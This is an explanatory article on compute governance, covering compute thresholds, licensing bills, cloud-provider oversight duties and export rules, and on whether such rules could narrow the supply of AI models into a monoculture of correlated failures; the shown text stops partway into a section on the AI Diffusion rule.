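# Compute governance and the risk of AI model monoculture

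## What compute governance and model monoculture are

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence by controlling chips, data centres and computing services. "Compute" is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Governments took an interest in it because the most capable models need enormous amounts, and because a building full of chips is much easier to find than software. Model monoculture means that many decision-makers, such as banks, hospitals or government offices, rely on the same AI model or on closely similar ones. The concern linking the two is that rules on compute could leave only a few companies able to supply models, so that one fault or bad judgment is repeated wherever those models are used.

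### Training and running a foundation model

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that many products and organizations build on. The chatbot ChatGPT, for example, is a product built on the GPT foundation models. A provider is a company that offers such a model to users, directly or through a cloud service.

To make an AI model, a developer first collects and cleans a very large body of text, images and other data. Pre-training comes next and uses the most computing. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training procedure corrects its mistakes by adjusting its weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training,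 the developer refines the model for particular uses, which takes less computing but a lot of human labour.

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single step of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and finds that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Developers keep paying for more compute because performance on the training task improves predictably as compute, data and model size grow. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) base much of their case for regulating compute on this pattern, though they acknowledge that compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do.

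Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, takes far less compute per answer than training does, but the total becomes large over many answers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half to serve around a billion users. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a regulator can regulate both developers through those companies.

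### Why compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues attribute the appeal of compute to four properties.

Compute is detectable because large training runs need data centres that draw as much power as a city. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* covers 96 AI sites, measured from satellite images and permits, with a combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts for computing equipment alone. The method also works abroad. For Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia, analysts used the blur of spinning fans on the cooling towers, among other evidence, to judge which buildings were running. They estimated that the site had 170 megawatts of power and the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Satellite images cannot show which model is training inside, so a regulator needs the data centre's owner to report that.

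Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another. Data and algorithms are not excludable once they are public, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

The third property is that compute can be quantified. Inspectors can count chips, and each type has a known speed, so a legislature can set a numerical threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of compute thresholds, lists this as one of their strengths, along with the chance to intervene early. It rejects tests of dangerous abilities as the main threshold because such tests cannot cover every risk and can miss failures nobody thought to look for.

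Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Each of these firms is a potential control point, a place where a regulator can observe or stop AI use. The authors rated compute against the other ingredients of AI, and against the finished model:

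| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The bottom right cell is relevant to monoculture because it shows the supply of trained models as highly concentrated. The paper already gave this rating in February 2024, when the main US reporting rule was less than four months old.

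These advantages are shrinking. Algorithms improve each year, so reaching a given level of performance takes less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies two other problems. Developers can improve a model by using more compute when it answers, which a limit on training compute does not cover, and they can use little compute to train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation). Sastry and colleagues reply that the best models will still come from the few developers who use the most compute, and that governments can regulate those developers. The reply is reasonable, but it means that compute governance works best in a market with few leading developers, which is the condition that worries people about monoculture.

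Governments and their advisers have four main instruments:

- A compute threshold attaches legal duties, such as reporting or safety testing, to any model whose training used more than a set number of FLOP.
- Licensing requires a developer to obtain official permission before training or releasing a model.
- Export controls stop companies from selling advanced chips, or the equipment for making them, to buyers in certain countries.
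- Duties on cloud companies oblige them to check who their customers are and to report very large computing jobs.

Governments also buy or subsidise computing for universities and small firms. This form of compute governance should increase the number of organizations able to build models.

### What monoculture means

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a region that plants a single crop can lose everything to one disease. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) begin with this analogy in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* but warn against basing a conclusion on it. Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan had earlier defined monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the definition to include similar systems, such as those that share training data. The wider definition suits foundation models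 better, since different companies seldom deploy the same model in exactly the same form.

Monoculture can do harm in two ways. One is correlated failure, which means that failures occur together more often than they would if they were independent. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes the mechanism in British finance. Each firm makes a sensible choice of supplier but cannot see how many others made the same choice. An outage, a bias or a security hole in the shared model then reaches all of them at once.

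The other is outcome homogenization, in which the same people receive the same result from many supposedly separate decision-makers. A job applicant whom one screening program dislikes may find every employer closed to her. Bommasani and colleagues measure this with a ratio. The top is the share of people who fail with every decision-maker. The bottom is the share one would expect if the failures were independent, which is the product of the separate failure rates:

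H = P(all k decision-makers fail the person) ÷ (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Suppose three employers each reject 20 percent of applicants. If they decided independently, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, of applicants would be rejected by all three. H is the actual percentage rejected by all three divided by this expected percentage. If the actual percentage is 8, H is 10. If the three employers reject exactly the same people, the actual percentage is 20 and H is 25.

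A value of H above 1 does not by itself prove that the employers share software. Suppose half the applicants are so well qualified that nobody rejects them, and each employer independently rejects 40 percent of the rest. Each employer still rejects 20 percent overall, but 3.2 percent of applicants are rejected everywhere and H is 4, although the employers have nothing in common except the applicants. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that whether models agree "too much" depends on what the analyst assumes independence would look like, and on which models and test items are compared.

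### Few companies, few models, similar behaviour

Discussions of monoculture often run together three conditions that can occur separately. Imagine ten lenders that use AI to screen loan applications.

In one version, all ten lenders buy from a single company, which trains a separate model for each on that lender's own records. The models make different mistakes, so a bias in one affects only the lender that uses it, although all ten suffer if the company goes bankrupt or its servers fail.

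In another case, the lenders buy from ten companies that all started from the same open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. Each company has retrained the model so heavily that the ten lenders turn down different people. Bommasani and colleagues found some support for the idea that retraining can make decisions differ in this way when they tested shared foundation models for images and language. Fine-tuning, which updates the model itself, gave less homogeneous outcomes than linear probing, which leaves the model fixed and trains only a simple classifier on top. A flaw in the shared weights might still affect all ten lenders.

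The ten lenders could instead use ten models, each trained from scratch by a different company, and still reject the same applicants. A lender could not then escape the shared error by switching supplier. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists what such models can share: the same basic design, public web text and methods of training on human feedback.

Statistics on concentration usually concern only the first condition. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These figures measure who owns the chips, not how many models run on them or how similar those models are.

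### The argument as a chain of four links

The case that compute rules produce a harmful monoculture needs four claims to hold in order:

1. Compute rules reduce the number of providers.
2. Fewer providers means fewer models in use.
3. Fewer models means more correlated failures and more homogenized outcomes.
4. That harm exceeds what society gains from easier oversight.

The argument against the rules fails if any link in it fails, though other problems may remain. For instance, if the first link fails, monoculture could still be dangerous, but repealing the rules would not fix it.

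The first link would be supported if developers stopped short of a threshold, merged or left a market and could show that compliance costs were the reason. It would also be supported if the number of developers fell where rules apply but not elsewhere. Finding the same concentration in both places would refute it. That outcome is quite possible, since regulation may not be the only cause of concentration. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) lists the cost of capital, the pull of large data holdings and the clustering of talent alongside "regulatory moats". The instruments may also differ in their effects. Sastry and colleagues report a concern that US export controls are helping China develop its own chip supply faster, which could in time add providers.

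Leading advocates of compute governance take this first link seriously. Sastry and colleagues list centralization and concentration of power among its risks, and *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) warns that companies might try to capture their regulators. Several co-authors of the paper by Sastry and colleagues worked at OpenAI, which Heim, Anderljung and colleagues themselves cite as grounds for healthy suspicion in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. Since a large developer stands to gain from barriers to entry, the warning carries some weight when it comes from people who worked at one. But it includes no estimate of how likely the harm is, and it covers the abuse of political and economic power, not the risk of models failing together.

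The second link isn't automatic, even though a provider that closes takes its models with it. As the example of the lenders shows, one company can maintain many distinct models, and ten companies can resell the same one. To test the link, researchers would need each foundation model's share of use before and after a provider leaves. If use spreads across the remaining companies' separate models, the loss of one provider may matter little. Such figures are hard to get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers and regulators struggle to see the full range of applications that depend on a given model.

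Either of two opposite findings could break the third link. Separately built models might fail together about as often as copies of one model do, so adding models would give no protection. Or copies of one model might fail on different cases after each user has adapted them, so having few models would do little damage. A fair test compares, on the same tasks, pairs of systems that share a base model with pairs that do not, allowing for tasks that are hard for every system. Early results from Bommasani and colleagues are mixed. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more homogeneous, but sharing a foundation model did so only sometimes.

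The fourth link is a comparison, and both sides of it are disputed. Hedden and Raghavan argue that the harm is smaller than it looks. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people end up without work whether employers use one algorithm or ninety, because the runner-up at one firm becomes the first choice at the next. They also think a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect, since the results trace back to one ranking. The first point holds only if the number of places is fixed. They concede that if each firm accepts anyone above a set score, more people are accepted by at least one firm when the algorithms differ. Lending may often work that way. The point also doesn't apply to outages, because when a service stops everywhere, one user's loss isn't another's gain. A record of large losses from simultaneous failures, along with inspections that found little, would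 support the link. It would be weakened by cases in which a regulator found a serious flaw at one company and had it fixed for every user sooner than it could have across dozens of suppliers.

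## How compute thresholds and licences affect who can build large models

Compute rules could reduce the number of providers, the first step towards a monoculture, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A developer needs roughly the same lawyers, written safety plan and tests whether its model is large or very large. If compliance cost $10 million, for example, it would take up 1 percent of a $1 billion project but 20 percent of a $50 million one, which may be enough to send the smaller project's investors elsewhere. If every developer had to pay, the smallest would drop out first.

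A compute threshold reverses the effect because it exempts developers below it. The $50 million company pays nothing while its billion-dollar rival still pays 1 percent, so the rule puts the larger company at a slight disadvantage. The risk shifts to developers just over the threshold, which owe the full amount and may struggle to absorb it.

A rough calculation shows how large that developer is. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40 percent of that. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in several American laws, then takes about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, costs a tenth as much. The hypothetical $10 million bill would be about 7 percent of the cost of the first run and 70 percent of the second. The true shares are smaller because real budgets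 also include salaries and failed experiments, but duties still need to be cheaper under a low threshold than under a high one.

### Staying just under the line

A threshold also gives some developers a reason to train less. Suppose the threshold is $140 million of compute and crossing it costs $10 million. A developer that planned to spend $150 million, and expected only $4 million of extra profit from crossing, would earn more by staying below the threshold. One that planned to spend $700 million and expected $200 million of extra profit would still cross it. Avoidance should therefore be common only just above the threshold, where a developer can cut a run by a few percent and lose little performance.

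In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that a developer may be able to stay under a compute threshold without training less, by disputing which compute counts. The law has to specify whether to count the compute another model used to generate text in the training data, and how to count a run that crashes and restarts from a saved copy. Regulators who suspect a developer of undercounting would have to audit its training practices, which costs both sides money and may not make anyone safer.

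*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an earlier essay from Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, compares compute thresholds with the size tests in American banking law. Banks generally want to grow, so a size test works against that aim. Compute is an expense that developers already try to reduce, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. The models that stay below the threshold may be just as capable as those it was meant to cover.

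Stopping just below a compute threshold weakens the rules as safety measures, but it does not obviously reduce the number of providers. A developer that stops at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is still in the market. Competition would suffer if mid-sized companies settled below the threshold and stopped challenging the leaders, but so far this concern rests on reasoning about their incentives.

### The thresholds already enacted

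The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's provider must evaluate and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, as Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Providers of smaller general-purpose models must still produce technical documentation and a copyright policy.

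California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bases developers' duties on training compute and revenue. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a transparency report on release and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses similar thresholds. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

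| Law | Training compute | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Evaluate and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million for the fullest duties | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers, a published safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million for the fullest duties | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours |

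None of these laws makes a developer wait for official permission before release.

California lawmakers added a $100 million revenue test to avoid over-burdening smaller startups, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee (2025) later recorded that they had raised the threshold to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, both in response to opponents. A startup with wealthy backers but little revenue could therefore train a very large model and face only the lighter duties.

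Compute thresholds apply to few companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says SB 53 covers only a handful, though it reports a worry about a "regulatory cliff" at the thresholds. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from developers training models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and from owners of very large computing clusters, and estimated that at most 15 companies would have to report. The lower European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers more models, and Epoch AI had identified over 30 above it by mid-2025.

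The same American proposal, which never took effect, contains one of the few official estimates of compliance costs, about 5,000 hours of work a year for all the companies together. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is $1 million, or about $67,000 for each of 15 companies. Each company's share would add 0.05 percent to the cost of the $140 million training run above, too little to make a company that could afford the run abandon it.

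The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated a higher share for a different product, a "high-risk" system such as hiring software. For a system costing €170,000, it put compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 and verification at another €3,000 to €7,500, which together make up roughly 5 to 9 percent of the system's cost. The estimate predates the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so it cannot be applied to them, but it shows that the burden is proportionally heavier when the regulated product is cheap.

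### Licensing, from 2023 to the bills of 2026

Under a reporting requirement, a developer can release its model once the paperwork is done. Licensing adds delay and the chance of refusal. Delay hurts small companies more. A start-up that spends $20 million a month and has nothing else to sell loses $60 million in a three-month wait, while an established provider can keep selling its previous model.

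In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime that September. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts OpenAI's open support for licensing in this period with the federal government's later opposition to state rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required only reports from developers training models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Hawley and Blumenthal returned that year with a bill for government testing before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would have put the Department of Energy in charge of these approvals.

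Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is formally voluntary. One section invites developers to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Under a compute threshold, a developer can estimate before training whether its model will be covered, but it cannot calculate its result on a secret test. That uncertainty may deter small companies more than the access period itself.

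The way the government has applied the order makes this worse. Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says the large companies had read it, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Doubts about whether participation is truly voluntary had already appeared in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). In December the White House announced that AI companies would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX as the companies that also set January dates for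 control standards and board reviews.

Congress has three serious bills before it, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only full licensing regime. A developer of an advanced model would need approval before releasing it, which the comparison describes as in effect formalizing the administration's current approach.
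- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and set safety standards that models must meet. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, though the government could still stop a dangerous model.

The SAFE AI Act comes close to licensing, but it lets a model that meets the standards go on sale even if the Secretary does nothing. Under MONITOR, the model cannot be sold until an official acts, so an understaffed regulator would slow new entrants more.

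FRONTIER goes furthest in adjusting duties to a developer's size. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July 2026 version has three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one below. The spending figures cover AI development over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with over 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
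| Large | Revenue over $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

The most expensive duty, continuous outside assessment, falls on the companies best able to pay for it. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could also suspend it for 45 days on a provisional finding and 90 days on a final one. The Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it.

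Two details of the July text work against small developers. The fines, up to $1 million per violation per day, are not scaled to revenue, so a single violation lasting 50 days could cost a company with $50 million in annual sales a full year's sales, but a company with $5 billion only 1 percent. The compute count also includes "any subsequent substantial modification" along with the original training run. Read literally, this means a start-up that took an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and added 2 × 10²⁵ of its own would have a frontier model, even though it supplied less than a fifth of the compute. The bill leaves the definition of a substantial modification to later rules, which will matter a great deal to small developers.

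The number of regulators also matters, since each one can add its own fixed cost. The July version of the bill barred states from adding duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Trahan's November revision made the bill a federal minimum instead. None of the three bills now overrides stronger state laws. That may be good for safety, but any additional state requirements will be harder on companies with small legal teams than on those with large ones.

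### Whether the rules entrench incumbents

Critics of licensing think it would protect the companies that already lead. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023) that falling training costs would make licensing impossible to enforce, and that it would concentrate the industry. Neel Guha and colleagues examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), and warned that licensing could raise barriers to entry. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues more broadly that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the companies they mean to regulate, and that the resulting guardrails "double as moats", a problem economists call regulatory capture.

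Defenders of thresholds also worry about small firms. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* was written after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a compute threshold. It argues that if regulators judged every model by its actual dangers, every developer would have to pay for expensive tests and many start-ups would close, whereas a threshold confines the tests to a few companies that can afford them. The Institute for Law and AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* agrees that thresholds can spare small companies, academics and individual researchers. It treats a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating the number.

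The two sides are mostly discussing different rules, so both can be right. Narayanan and Kapoor object to requiring developers to ask permission, while Transformer defends a way of choosing which developers to test. A licence that applied only above a high threshold would avoid part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, but it would still be an obstacle for the next company trying to catch up with the leaders.

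The defence also depends on the threshold rising over time. If training compute for leading models keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest known run will grow from 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP in about five months. A company using a tenth of the leader's compute will then reach the 10²⁶ threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. They found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run's compute would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Hyperdimensional argues that both options have a problem, because a rising threshold covers only big companies that already test their models, while a fixed one eventually covers much of the industry. A rising threshold is less likely to reduce the number of providers.

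The record of 2025 and 2026 only partly fits the theory of regulatory capture. A company trying to keep out competitors should want expensive rules, but most of the lobbying was for lighter ones. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it, and the amendments exempted more companies from the fullest duties. A draft of Trump's June order allowed the government 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Lighter duties may be bad for safety, but they also help small developers.

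A federal bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated in October 2026 was criticised as both too weak and too broad. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and thought the company's business interests had prevailed. The investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A low threshold with weak duties would suit a large company fairly well, because it would avoid strict oversight while its smaller rivals took on paperwork. The harm to those rivals would depend on the cost of the paperwork, which is small for simple reporting if the Commerce Department's estimate is any guide.

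The unpublished federal framework is better evidence for the critics, because companies that have read it can plan their models and release dates around its rules, while newcomers have to guess what the rules are. The government could remove that advantage by publishing the document, or at least the parts that reveal nothing about the classified tests.

### Regulating companies instead of models

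Ball and Ramakrishnan propose replacing the compute threshold with regulation of the company itself. A developer would take on duties once its total yearly spending on AI research, or on compute, passed a set amount. These duties would cover the company's conduct as a whole, including how it protects its research secrets and watches for sabotage by its own staff.

Their case against thresholds based only on training compute rests largely on OpenAI's o1, which in September 2024 began the shift towards using more compute when a model answers. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and was almost certainly trained with less compute than the 10²⁶ threshold. Post-training had once used about 1 percent of a model's training compute, but industry observers were now estimating 10 to 20 percent. A law based only on training compute can therefore miss a dangerous small model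 from a rich laboratory and still cover a harmless large one. Caputo adds that if developers find more routes to advanced capabilities, regulators will have to deal with many more companies and can no longer rely on knowing the few that matter.

A spending trigger makes it easier for new companies to enter the market, because a start-up that finds a cheap way to build a powerful model stays exempt. A large company cannot avoid the trigger by shrinking one training run. It could still try to split its spending among subsidiaries, so FRONTIER's upper tiers count affiliates together. The drawback is that a small company's cheaply built model can also be dangerous, yet the trigger would miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this because they count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, and because the regulator's main task, for now, is to learn what those firms are doing.

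A spending trigger still gives a company nearing the limit a reason to hold back, but a weaker one, because the company would have to restrain its whole research programme rather than just one model. FRONTIER's graduated tiers replace one large step in requirements with several smaller ones, and its combination of compute, revenue and spending looks like the better design for keeping new developers in the market.

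### Market concentration after the GDPR

The compute laws are too new for anyone to measure their effect on the number of developers. The closest well-studied precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018 and also imposed large fixed costs.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside vendors that supplied them with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. A week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began in 2018, the sites' use of vendors for EU visitors had fallen by 15 percent. Sites dropped small vendors more readily than large ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every firm's market share. Vendors owned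 by Google and Facebook gained relative share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert et al., 2022) found a similar pattern across 110,000 websites, with Google gaining share in advertising and analytics. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. Because the law reached almost every app in the store, it is hard to find an unaffected group for comparison, and other changes in the app market could account for part of the drop.

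These results show that a fixed cost can shrink a market quickly when every firm has to bear it. The GDPR applies to companies of almost any size, whereas laws with compute thresholds impose their main duties only on the largest developers. A modest legal bill may be too much for an app that can be made for a few thousand dollars, but it is negligible next to the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. The app study is therefore a better guide to how regulation affects small firms that build products on foundation models, in places where the law covers them, than to how it affects the developers of those models.

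The study of websites may apply better here, because the vendors lost business through their customers' choices. A website could be liable for what its vendors did with visitors' data, so it had reason to keep the well-known ones. A hospital or bank choosing an AI model might likewise prefer a provider with a published safety framework and an outside audit, even though the law requires neither from smaller providers. In that case, a small developer below the threshold would avoid compliance costs but still lose customers.

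## What compute rules ask of large cloud providers and give them in return

Because many leading developers rent their computing, governments can place duties on cloud companies as well as on developers. These rules add to cloud companies' costs, but some also give favoured providers easier access to chips and foreign markets. Both effects could help the largest cloud companies, which also build and sell AI models and invest in the companies that make them.

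### Clouds as intermediary regulators

Banks already do some of the government's watching for it. They check who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious payments. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that cloud companies do the same for the largest AI projects. They give the clouds four jobs:

- Security means protecting models and training data from theft.
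- Record keeping means storing information on who rented how much compute, so that investigators can trace a model after an accident.
- Verification means checking a customer's identity, and whether its account of a job fits the way it uses the hardware.
- Enforcement means refusing, slowing or cutting off compute for a customer that breaks the rules.

A cloud provider could keep most records private and give them to the government only under a warrant or when it suspected a violation. A law might still require it to report very large training runs immediately.

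Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. A company asks to rent 32,000 H100 chips for three months, which is about what such a run needs. The cloud provider checks who owns the company and asks what the chips are for. If they are for a run above the threshold, the provider asks for proof that the company has notified the government. If the company says it will train many small models, but the traffic between the machines looks like one enormous run, the provider can demand an explanation and refer the case to the regulator.

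Heim and colleagues see this as a more precise tool than a ban on chip exports, because a cloud provider can cut off one customer without affecting the others. A government can't easily take back a chip that has already reached its buyer.

### What a cloud can see

Cloud providers know a lot about the size of a customer's job and very little about its content. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and read the privacy policies of others to find out what data providers collect.

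| Information | What it reveals | Does the cloud have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer claims to be | Yes | Often |
| Chips rented and hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the job looks like training | Usually | Yes, at a cost in efficiency |
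| Activity inside each machine | A closer estimate of compute used | Sometimes | Yes, at a cost in efficiency |
| Code, training data and model | What the model is and what it has learned | No | Not applicable |

The billing record is the most useful of these. A customer that rented only enough chips for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP cannot have completed a run of 10²⁶ there, whatever it claims. It could, however, do the other half at a second cloud. Banks call this "structuring" when a customer splits a large payment into small ones that nobody has to report. Heim and colleagues think it would be hard at the frontier. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last, so a developer would have to spread the work over more than ten clouds to stay under a threshold set just above existing models, and few clouds are big enough to take part. Structuring gets easier as the number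 of large clouds grows, so here too oversight is easier in a concentrated market.

Recognising the type of job is less reliable. Software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs from a supercomputer at MIT told ten AI model designs apart with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues point out that researchers had run most of the jobs in such studies themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high. For example, suppose a cloud provider runs 1,000 large jobs a year, 20 of them frontier training, and its software classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It will flag 19 of the 20 frontier jobs and 49 of the other 980, so about seven in ten alarms will be false. Follow-up questions should clear most of these, but a start-up with no compliance staff will find the questions harder to answer than a large developer will.

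A cloud provider also can't tell from this information whether a developer ran a required safety test or which data the developer used. For the same reason, the provider can close a customer's account but generally can't block one particular model. Chips with a sealed processing area may eventually let a customer prove which tests it ran and which data it used without showing its code, a technique called confidential computing. Nobody had fully validated it for this purpose when Heim and colleagues wrote.

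### Identity checks and the smaller cloud

The first American attempt at such a scheme was President Biden's October 2023 order, which told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and report any that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The rules the department proposed in January 2024 would have made American providers and their foreign resellers verify every foreign customer, including those that rented very little. Heim and colleagues report that critics thought this wider check would do little against cyberattacks and would harm privacy and American providers' foreign sales. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the AI part of the proposal.

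Heim and colleagues give two views of how such duties would affect competition. In their list of unsolved problems, they warn that heavier requirements on clouds and customers could keep smaller firms out and further concentrate power among the largest clouds. Elsewhere, they expect the effect to be limited because the duties would apply only to clouds that can host jobs costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. These views can both be true, but the second holds only for a narrow rule. Checking every foreign customer, by contrast, adds another fixed cost, which burdens small clouds most.

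The scheme is also weak among the largest companies, where the cloud provider and the developer are often partners or the same company. Google trains its models in its own data centres. Microsoft had a large financial stake in OpenAI, and Amazon had one in Anthropic. Both sides would lose money if a report to the government delayed a model, and Heim and colleagues describe the incentive to collude on false reports as unusually strong. They suggest outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers, limits on such partnerships under competition law, and perhaps licences for cloud providers. Licensing would improve oversight of existing providers but make it harder for new ones to enter the market.

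### The universal validated end user

Heim and colleagues also suggested that countries might have to adopt cloud oversight in return for access to the best chips. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, issued a rule that offered companies a similar bargain. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with some exceptions.

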